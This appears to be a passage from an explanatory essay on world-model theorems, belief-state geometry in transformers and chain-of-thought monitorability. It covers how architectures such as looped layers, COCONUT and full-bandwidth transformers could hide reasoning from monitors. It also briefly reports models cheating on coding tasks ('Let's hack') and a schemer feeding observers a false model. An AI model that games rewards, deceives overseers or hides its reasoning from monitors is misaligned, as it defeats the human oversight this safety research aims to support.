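Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but for agents trained for 10,000 steps, it hardly changed after depth 100. By then the method had probably extracted nearly all the information the agents contained, and most of the remaining error came from the agents rather than the method.

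To compare agents, the researchers found the greatest depth at which each kept its average failure rate to 4%. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as in the bound. This is encouraging because every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents.

The experiment is weaker evidence that capable agents come to contain world models, because these agents were designed to have them. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment was a fair test of the extraction method, which used only the agents' choices, but a harder test would use agents that weren't designed to have a model, for which the theorem is most interesting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation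 of it.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals all have to come true at the next step, nobody can use its policy to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect.

Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and people only ask it to open the door immediately. If it always pushes, an observer learns that pushing works at least as often as pulling. But pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing 3% and pulling 2%. The robot only has to know which action is better, not how well either one works.

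An engineer who wants a system that knows little about its environment might therefore give it only immediate goals. The theorem shows that such a system doesn't need a world model, although training may still produce one.

A more demanding form of competence has the opposite effect. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Suppose a light and a fan always come on together when the robot flips a switch. To achieve goals in that building, the robot needs to know how often they come on, but not which one triggers the other. It would need to know that to predict whether the fan will still come on after an electrician disconnects the light. How much an engineer can conclude from assuming that a system is competent therefore depends on what the system has to be good at.

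### A coin toss in the dark

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees its state, which isn't true of many real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

For agents that act at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the red and green buttons picks the likelier side half the time, so it has at least half the best possible chance of success for any door. An observer learns nothing about the door from its choices. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the likelier side when the difference is large enough, so an observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The guarantee is looser than in the original theorem. For a door that opens half the time and an agent that never falls short,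 the error at depth 51 is at most about 0.18, rather than 0.1.

Surprisingly, the extension to agents that can't fully see their state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explained that this happens because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. For example, a robot in complete darkness can press a button and then move about at random. It will eventually have pushed the door ten times, perhaps without knowing it, so the only decision that matters is which button to press first. If the goals were about what the robot observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes thinks penalising slowness might also make the result false.

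This explanation makes the original theorem less surprising too. The either-or goals are close to exam questions about probabilities, so an agent that does well on them has to know the answers. A robot excellent at deliveries may never have been given a goal like "at most three openings in ten", and may be bad at it. Richens and colleagues expect that other kinds of task would also force an agent to learn a model, but they left finding them to future work.

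Cifuentes took a step in that direction by showing that simpler goals are enough. With 25 pushes, the two sides of the original goal cover all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible orders of successes and failures. His version compares only an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. If the door opens with probability 0.3, a perfect robot would rather try for two openings in a row (a 9% chance) than ten failures in a row (2.8%), but it would rather try for ten failures than three openings (2.7%). These two choices already put the probability between about 0.245 and 0.302. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original bound.

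*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the premise in another way, by requiring the agent to do well only on average. It proves that if an agent does well on a suitable set of bets about the future, its memory must distinguish between any histories that imply different futures. Researchers also look for such distinctions by probing trained networks. But the agent's choices on even bets don't generally reveal the probabilities. Someone who always backs the likelier side of an even bet on rain makes the same choice whether the chance of rain is 60% or 90%. An observer can learn more by varying the threshold at which the agent should accept a bet. Recovering the rules by which the environment changes requires further assumptions, which may hold for restricted tasks that people can reset and repeat.

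### Nobody is good at everything

Richens and colleagues state their premise for every goal up to depth *n*. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that imperfect agents can't keep satisfying that premise as *n* grows. The result covers deterministic agents that choose using only the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some goal, though the goal may be very deep.

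Small shortfalls can compound quickly. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of achieving each of a series of independent sub-goals, its chance of achieving all of them is 37% of the best possible for 100 sub-goals and less than 1% of the best possible for 500.

This doesn't refute the original theorem, which is about a fixed depth. But Richens and colleagues also pointed out that, at any failure rate below 1, the extracted model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the depth increases. Imperfect agents of the kind Lu and colleagues studied can't meet that condition at every depth.

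Lu and colleagues proposed checking one transition at a time. If an agent does well enough on goals about the door, its policy contains an accurate estimate of how often the door opens, even if it contains little information about the rest of the building. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original bound. But this advantage depends on a low failure rate. If the failure rate *δ* is 0.2 and the door opens half the time, their bound never falls below about 0.083, however deep the goals are.

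The check also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past records. So an auditor can use the check to confirm that the agent knows something the auditor already knows, but not to learn facts about the environment.

Lu and colleagues argued that this outside information is needed because, if an agent does badly at its goals in the real world, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. For example, a robot that always presses the green button looks skilled to an observer who believes the door nearly always opens.

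They also ran a larger test in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it hadn't. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. This agent also planned with a model it had built from experience, so the test shows that the method can find gaps in such a model, but not how well it would work on a large neural network.

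### What an engineer can exclude

The theorem doesn't help an engineer choose among the eight designs considered earlier, because any of them could satisfy its premise, with or without a hidden state or a search. Its design content on that list is therefore 0 bits. It does rule out a specification in which an agent is good at varied long-term goals but its policy contains no information about how its environment works. This follows from the competence premise alone, without any facts about networks.

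Some people did want a general agent without a world model, because learning an accurate model of a complicated environment is hard and Brooks's approach seemed to avoid it. Richens and colleagues concluded that nobody can avoid it, and took this as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. But the theorem applies equally to a system with a built-in model and to a transformer without one, so the case for building one in must rest on other advantages, such as being able to inspect the model.

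"Contains" also means less than it might seem to. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The term "world model" is loose too. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The error bound is more informative than the title because it specifies which facts about the environment someone could recover and how accurately.

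Those facts could be useful for safety. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment so that people can check an agent's plans before it acts. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting this model from the agent itself. The extracted model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, which is also when people will most need to check its plans.

The obvious obstacle to using this method is the size of the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and the maze has nearly two million. A computer screen with only 100 independent on/off features has 2¹⁰⁰ states. The method also assumes the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it gets. A schemer that pressed the wrong button on purpose would give the observer a false model.

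Competence is easier to measure than a utility function, which Richens and colleagues consider an advantage of their theorem. But the failure rate compares an agent with the best possible policy, and working out how well that policy would do requires knowledge of the environment. The researchers had that knowledge because they generated the 20 states themselves. An engineer can count a warehouse robot's successful deliveries, but may not know how many a perfect robot would have made, and so may be unable to calculate its failure rate.

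The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other is a particular problem for safety because it excludes fatal accidents and permanent shutdown, the dead end in Turner and colleagues' fork. The method estimates a probability from goals that involve trying the same action many times, and an agent can't be permanently shut down more than once. Other kinds of goals might avoid this problem, but the current theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent knows what its off switch does.

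## Belief states inside trained networks

Richens and colleagues extract a model of the environment from an agent's choices, so their theorem doesn't show where a network stores that information or in what form. For networks that predict sequences, researchers can start from a more detailed theory called computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes what a predictor must remember to predict as well as possible. The predictor must distinguish pasts that imply different futures, and it can forget all other differences.

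Suppose a machine has two hidden states and always stays in the one it starts in. In the first state it prints "1" with probability 0.8, in the second with probability 0.2, and otherwise it prints "0". An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" should put the probability of the first state at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second "1" raises this to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, while a "0" after the first "1" brings it back to 0.5. This probability is the observer's belief state, and it contains everything in the past that helps with prediction. If the belief is *b*, the next symbol will be "1" with probability 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), which is 0.68 after a single "1". The sequences "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to the same belief, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to store which symbol came first.

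Two pasts can also give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who arrives in the middle and sees "0, 1" knows that the random bit comes next and a 0 follows it. After "1, 0", the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next symbol would confuse these two pasts and make worse predictions one step later.

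A recurrent network receives each symbol once and retains only its hidden state, so it provably must hold belief states to predict as well as possible. A transformer can access earlier symbols and could perhaps calculate the odds for each new symbol from scratch. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesized that transformers hold belief states in their activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes an input.

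### A fractal in a triangle

They tested the hypothesis on hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and print letters. One of them, Mess3, has three states and three letters. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints its state's letter with probability 0.85. A belief about Mess3's current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. Plotting the beliefs that follow from every possible sequence of letters gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

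The fractal depends only on the process, so the researchers could draw it before training a network. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and recorded the 64 activations in its last layer for every sequence of up to ten letters. They looked for beliefs in these activations with a linear probe, which estimates each probability as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The probe's estimates formed the same fractal.

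A flexible enough probe could produce a pattern that isn't in the network, but this one had only 65 adjustable numbers for each probability, and there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten letters. When the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, becoming more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

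Another process prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the transformer matched the theoretical distances closely, with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-symbol odds much less well (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. The pattern was spread across layers, so the probe found all of it only when the researchers combined the activations from every layer.

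These precise predictions come from a theory that assumes nothing about transformers, so a general claim can be detailed. But the theory requires only that the information be present. One hand-built transformer predicts the random-bit process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The theory of prediction alone therefore doesn't imply that a simple probe will work. The probe's success is a discovery about what training tends to produce.

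### What attention adds up

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, and each update starts from the belief that the last one produced. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, handles all the positions at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with one layer could approximate Bayes' rule under this restriction. It could start from the belief it would have before seeing anything, and then add the change that each symbol would cause by itself:

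belief ≈ starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief).

In the example with two hidden states, a "1" alone moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, so it contributes +0.3, and a "0" contributes −0.3. Adding these contributions to the initial 0.5 gives the correct belief for "1, 0", which is 0.5, but for "1, 1" it gives 1.1, which is too large to be a probability. Under Bayes' rule, the second "1" adds only about 0.14, because the observer already favours the first state.

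The approximation is better for Mess3, where the state changes and old letters matter less. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, a letter's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* at each step. Suppose *x* is 0.15, which makes the factor 0.55, and the process prints the matching letter 60% of the time. A letter A then contributes about +0.27 to the probability of state A when it first appears, and +0.15 one step later. After "A, A" the sum is about 0.75, while Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After a third A, the sum is 0.83 and Bayes' rule gives 0.79.

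These small differences produce a visibly different fractal, and Piotrowski and colleagues found it in the activations just after attention. The attention weights shrank by the predicted factor at each step, and the contributions of the three letters pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. The predicted fractal matched the activations closely when the process printed the matching letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually less well outside that range. But the vectors that represent the letters at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the researchers don't know why.

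The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then reshaped this fractal into the one the general theory predicts. In deeper transformers, Piotrowski and colleagues found that later layers refine the first layer's approximation. A researcher who knew only the general theory would have predicted the final result but could not have explained the intermediate one.

The correction also leads to advice about design. If *x* is above 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative. With *x* at 0.5, an A is evidence for state A now, evidence against it one step later, and weaker evidence for it the step after that. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one copy of the mechanism) can't make a letter's contribution alternate between positive and negative. One-layer transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry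 and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. An engineer with this kind of data can therefore rule out a one-layer, one-head transformer. This supports the critics of general claims, because the theory of prediction describes what the network should represent, but ruling out the design also requires a fact about attention.

### Recurrent networks

If the geometry comes from the data, networks with other architectures should learn it too. Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), on the same processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). All four architectures learned essentially the same geometry. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between pairs of beliefs matched the theory with an *R*² of 0.99 to 1.00. Untrained networks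 fit poorly, so the match wasn't due to the architectures or the probe.

Two of the processes were especially demanding because no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce them. Mathematics from quantum theory, or from a generalisation of it, describes each one with a few numbers. The networks ran on ordinary computers and were not given this description, but their activations matched it. The match was much weaker for the beliefs of a simpler model that used only the last three symbols (*R*² of 0.36 to 0.56).

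Because the networks are alike in this respect, a claim can cover all of them and still be exact. But they were alike because all of them had learned to predict well, and some architectures can't do that on harder tasks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) drew a new hidden Markov model for every sequence and put its rules at the start. A network therefore had to apply rules it had never seen, and learning a single process during training wasn't enough. Transformers tracked the correct beliefs almost exactly, and so did Mamba, a newer design that carries a hidden state forward as LSTMs do. LSTMs failed, although they had more parameters than either. In another task, networks saw 16 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of a given symbol. Transformers got 100% right, Mamba 97.8%, and LSTMs 0.5%, which is about the same as guessing.

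Agarwal and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can't update beliefs about a hidden state that changes. That conclusion seems too strong, because the LSTMs that Riechers and colleagues trained updated such beliefs for Mess3. A more likely explanation is that LSTMs can learn one set of rules during training but struggle to follow new ones from a description.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions are the same for every architecture, but this doesn't determine which architectures can learn to make them. The general claim therefore has to assume that the network is competent, as the theorem about world models does. Once a network predicts well, an engineer can expect it to hold the right beliefs without knowing how it works, but she needs to know something about a design's architecture to tell in advance whether it will predict well.

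### Larger worlds and language models

Belief states quickly become too large to store as the world gains parts. Suppose the world has five parts with three hidden states each. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief about the whole takes 242 numbers (the last probability is fixed because they sum to 1). With 20 parts, it would take about 3.5 billion. But if the parts stay independent once we know what they have printed, separate beliefs about each part contain the same information. Each belief takes two numbers, so five parts need 10 and 20 parts need 40.

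In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such parts. Each symbol combined the outputs of all five, without marking which part had contributed what. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A larger network, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. In a further experiment the parts weren't independent, so keeping separate beliefs lost some information. The transformers still learned separate beliefs first and gradually added the missing dimensions, even though this made their early predictions worse.

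When the parts are independent, both forms allow perfect prediction, so the theory of what a predictor must remember gives no reason to expect one over the other. The tendency towards separate beliefs therefore comes from training or from the transformer architecture, and experiments only on transformers can't show which. This tendency matters for inspecting networks because a belief about one part is easier to find if it is stored separately.

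Language models can learn a new pattern from a prompt as well as from training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the 40 for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. With 20,000 letters in each prompt, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

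The researchers also tested whether the language models use these beliefs, which the 2024 experiments hadn't done. When they changed the activations for the last ten letters to represent a different belief, the model's prediction shifted to match it. Changes in the later layers produced predictions about as accurate as the model's normal ones, and sometimes more accurate. Inserting a random belief instead didn't produce the same shift.

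For three of the four families of process, probes also did surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended only on the one before it, or on nothing at all. Part of their high scores on the real strings therefore comes from something simpler than tracking the process, although the extra accuracy on those strings was roughly what the theory predicts. Balcells and colleagues also haven't established the theory's most far-reaching claim, that the models use their belief states to predict more than the next letter.

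The evidence from ordinary text is weaker, because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of language models. These shapes can appear without beliefs if different features cover different contexts. Only one candidate was supported by both its ability to predict and experiments that altered it.

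*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced the wording of text. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this ring wasn't the main pattern in the activations. The authors think this is because the hidden variable mattered little to the text.

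Shai and colleagues observe that the person writing is also a kind of hidden state, which a model has to infer from the conversation. If what people write depends on their age or mood, the theory rules out a model that a company might want, one that predicts their messages as well as possible but holds no information about either. Real models fall short of the best possible predictions, so the theory doesn't determine how much of this information a particular model could leave out.

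### Do different networks converge?

When researchers don't know the hidden states, they can't compare a network with a theoretical answer, but they can compare networks with each other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it, modern models learn surprisingly similar representations even if they differ in architecture, data and objective, and they may be converging on a single representation of the world. If they are, researchers could make detailed claims about capable networks in general.

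Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity by comparing neighbours. Suppose we run 1,000 photographs through a vision model and their captions through a language model. For each photograph, we list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and do the same for its caption in the language model. If the lists share three items, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that models that perform better also score as more similar, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that this trend is limited to the neighbour measure.

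Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded, and used the resulting scores to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared after the correction. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, even across images and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

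The choice of measure can affect a study's conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that a rise in one similarity score doesn't mean that every aspect of the geometry is converging.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes belief geometry as "a sort of universal Platonic representation". That is reasonable for a process like Mess3, where we can calculate the representation networks should converge on and check that transformers and LSTMs both do. For natural images and text, researchers don't agree on what the shared representation would be. The claim that has survived for images and text covers very different models but is much less precise, since it concerns neighbours but not distances.

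The difference matters for monitoring. Suppose an engineer has a probe that detects some belief in one network and wants to use it in another. If the two geometries match up to a linear map, as they nearly do for Mess3, she can estimate the map from some shared examples and use it to transfer the probe. If only the neighbour relations match, such a map may not exist, and she may have to build a new probe for each network.

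## Written reasoning in transformers

An engineer can follow reasoning that a model writes in English without using a probe. Many current language models write out long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run automated monitors that read this text and flag anything suspicious. Monitoring helps only if the text contains the reasoning that matters. In a transformer, some of that reasoning must appear in the text because of how the layers connect.

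### Why long calculations reach the page

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For each token, a transformer passes information up through its layers once. Each layer can use attention to look up what the layers below it calculated for earlier tokens, but nothing from its own level or above. In a transformer with 60 layers, a result that first appears at layer 40 is therefore available only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves 20 layers to build on it. Attention can't bring the result back to layer 1, however many tokens follow.

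A result computed in a later layer can return to the earlier layers only through the text. If the model writes "84", that token enters at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it with all 60 layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point. The limit applies only to steps that depend on earlier ones, since a transformer can do a vast number of independent calculations in parallel.

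Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone keeps swapping two of the cups. Following the ball through 1,024 swaps one at a time takes 1,024 steps in sequence. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Unless there is a much better shortcut, a transformer that has to answer immediately will fail once there are enough swaps, whereas one that writes down the ball's position after every swap can keep tracking it.

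Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much writing helps. The answer depends on how the number of tokens the model writes before answering grows with the length *n* of its input:

| Tokens written before answering | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of rounds of parallel work can solve |
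| About log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| About *n* | Any problem of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of *n* |

The limits in the first two rows assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text. Showing that the model can't solve a particular problem also requires conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The proofs of the abilities in the last two rows need further idealisations, such as attention that splits its weight equally among some tokens and ignores the rest. The safety argument relies on the limits, so it doesn't need those idealisations.

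The theorems don't give a number for any particular model. If each layer could do one round of combining, 60 layers would be enough for 2⁶⁰ swaps, far more than any text could list. The theorems are also about what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may never find that setting. Planning is a better case for monitoring than the cups. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, planning in Markov decision processes has no comparable shortcut. Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems are about worlds of this kind.

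### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a monitor might find something in a model's written reasoning. The model may need to write to do the task, or it may merely tend to write. Models that cheat on programming tasks have sometimes announced it in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack", although they might have been able to cheat without writing anything. Monitors can catch a lot of misbehaviour because of this tendency, but text with no sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model didn't need to write.

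When a model does need to write, the architecture guarantees that the text contains information the model uses, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models first learn to predict human writing, and so tend to use words as people do. Some dangerous actions don't require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms do, though they think it likely for many of them, such as sabotage that takes planning and has to escape notice. But a system that people already trust with important decisions might do harm without much reasoning.

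The guidance therefore needs a premise about training and another about danger, as well as the one about layers. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers work out how to measure monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and take them into account when deciding what to train or release. They suggest measuring:

- how readable the reasoning is;
- how well the model does when it can't write anything down;
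- whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer;
- how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in tests.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a low-compute method in which another language model scores the chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the expected reasoning it contains.

If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. But Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if supervising the model's reasoning made the model much better aligned.

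Several training choices could make the written reasoning less useful. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, and in earlier research such training sometimes made models drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive could make it a less faithful record of how the model produces its output. Even training a model only to make its final answers look good may affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but showing them the reasoning would put companies under pressure to make it look safe.

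Training can also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made worse in different ways. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

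Most of this practical advice applies to any model that reasons in text, not just transformers. The transformer architecture does, however, give engineers a reason to expect that a model will have to keep using the text as its tasks get harder.

### Measuring the unwritten part

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the argument more precise by defining "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in a system without a point people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three operations in sequence. The definition applies to any network. Finding the exact depth is usually too hard, but an engineer can calculate an upper bound from the design alone.

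Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. If our 60-layer transformer has *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072, its depth is about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Some changes to the design make little difference to this figure and others make a huge one:

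| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers | 4,920 |
| 60 layers, twice as wide | 5,160 |
| 120 layers | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, with each token going through them twice | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 steps of reasoning in internal states | 4.9 million |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth was above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Companies have mostly lengthened reasoning by letting models write more.

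The figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model learned them from material people can understand, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the tokens for a different kind of data. A developer can apply this definition before training. But text still counts as readable if ordinary reinforcement learning later turns it into gibberish, so developers have to check a low depth against the actual text.

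### Reasoning without the text

If a model can choose among 150,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers in the model's top layer, which it then discards. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that companies adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence. Companies would have the same reason to drop it if another method worked better.

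One alternative, a 2024 design called COCONUT, skips the token and feeds the top layer's numbers straight back in at the bottom. If nobody can read those numbers, each step of reasoning lengthens the unreadable computation by the full depth of the network, as in the last row of the table.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the tokens and fed the top layer's numbers back alongside them. They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Their best version scored 73.1% on a set of school maths problems, against 68.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion tokens. Training that version took about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary run on the same text. It also needed an extra pass over each question, but the feedback added less than 1% to the computation for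 each token it produced.

Wang and colleagues' models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of it had moved into the internal states. The effect was weaker after they trained the models on worked examples. They suspect this is because the examples came from ordinary token-by-token reasoning, so the models learned to write out every step again.

Wang and colleagues state that their full-bandwidth design doesn't increase how fast serial depth grows as the model writes, yet Sheffield and colleagues consider it especially concerning. Both can be right. Over 1,000 tokens, this design and an ordinary transformer can each do about 4.9 million operations in sequence. The ordinary transformer has to compress its results into a token after every 4,920 or so, but the full-bandwidth design has a second path that bypasses the tokens, so a monitor could miss far more of the computation.

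Looped transformers are a smaller change. They send each token through some of their layers several times before writing anything. This lengthens the hidden part of the calculation much as adding layers would, so two loops through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120. The model can still write out its reasoning token by token. The worry is that the number of loops is easy to increase, which would make the hidden part longer still.

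For other designs, the answer depends on whether people can read an intermediate state. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, with the architecture unchanged, the model's opaque serial depth is at most 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary model if people can read what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

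### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days earlier, The Information had reported that part of Astra used looped layers. According to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

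Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much the architecture contributed. Pachocki said the depth of Astra's calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this leaves room for a two- or threefold increase over the models just before Astra, since those may have been only as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. They say the cause of the decrease is unclear, but they think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

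A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), partly supports Pachocki. The researchers found that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

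The claim that long enough reasoning must pass through the text can provide less guidance over time, even if it remains true and the architecture stays the same. If models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require reasoning that long. Korbak and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2025.

Losing the ability to read models' chains of thought would be a real loss. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Kahn that reading them was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI said that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of its research, but that developers also need ways to audit models that don't depend on it.

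### What outlasts the transformer

The transformer argument gives engineers quite specific advice. An engineer who wants to rely on reading a model's reasoning can rule out the four of the eight earlier designs that carry a hidden state. Halving the options this way gives her 1 bit of information. She also knows what to measure and roughly how much reasoning each design can hide, which she can estimate only if she knows how the layers connect.

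But much of this advice soon goes out of date. Korbak and colleagues published theirs in July 2025, and about fourteen months later there were reports that a leading model had begun to loop its layers. The claim that long reasoning must pass through the text is false for a model that feeds its internal states back into its layers. Christiano's case for working on known architectures carries this risk, although his calculation allowed for it.

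Korbak and colleagues named new architectures as a threat to the advice "read the chain of thought", and they could do so because they knew why the advice worked. An engineer who knew only the rule might keep applying it to a full-bandwidth transformer, because that model still writes fluent reasoning.

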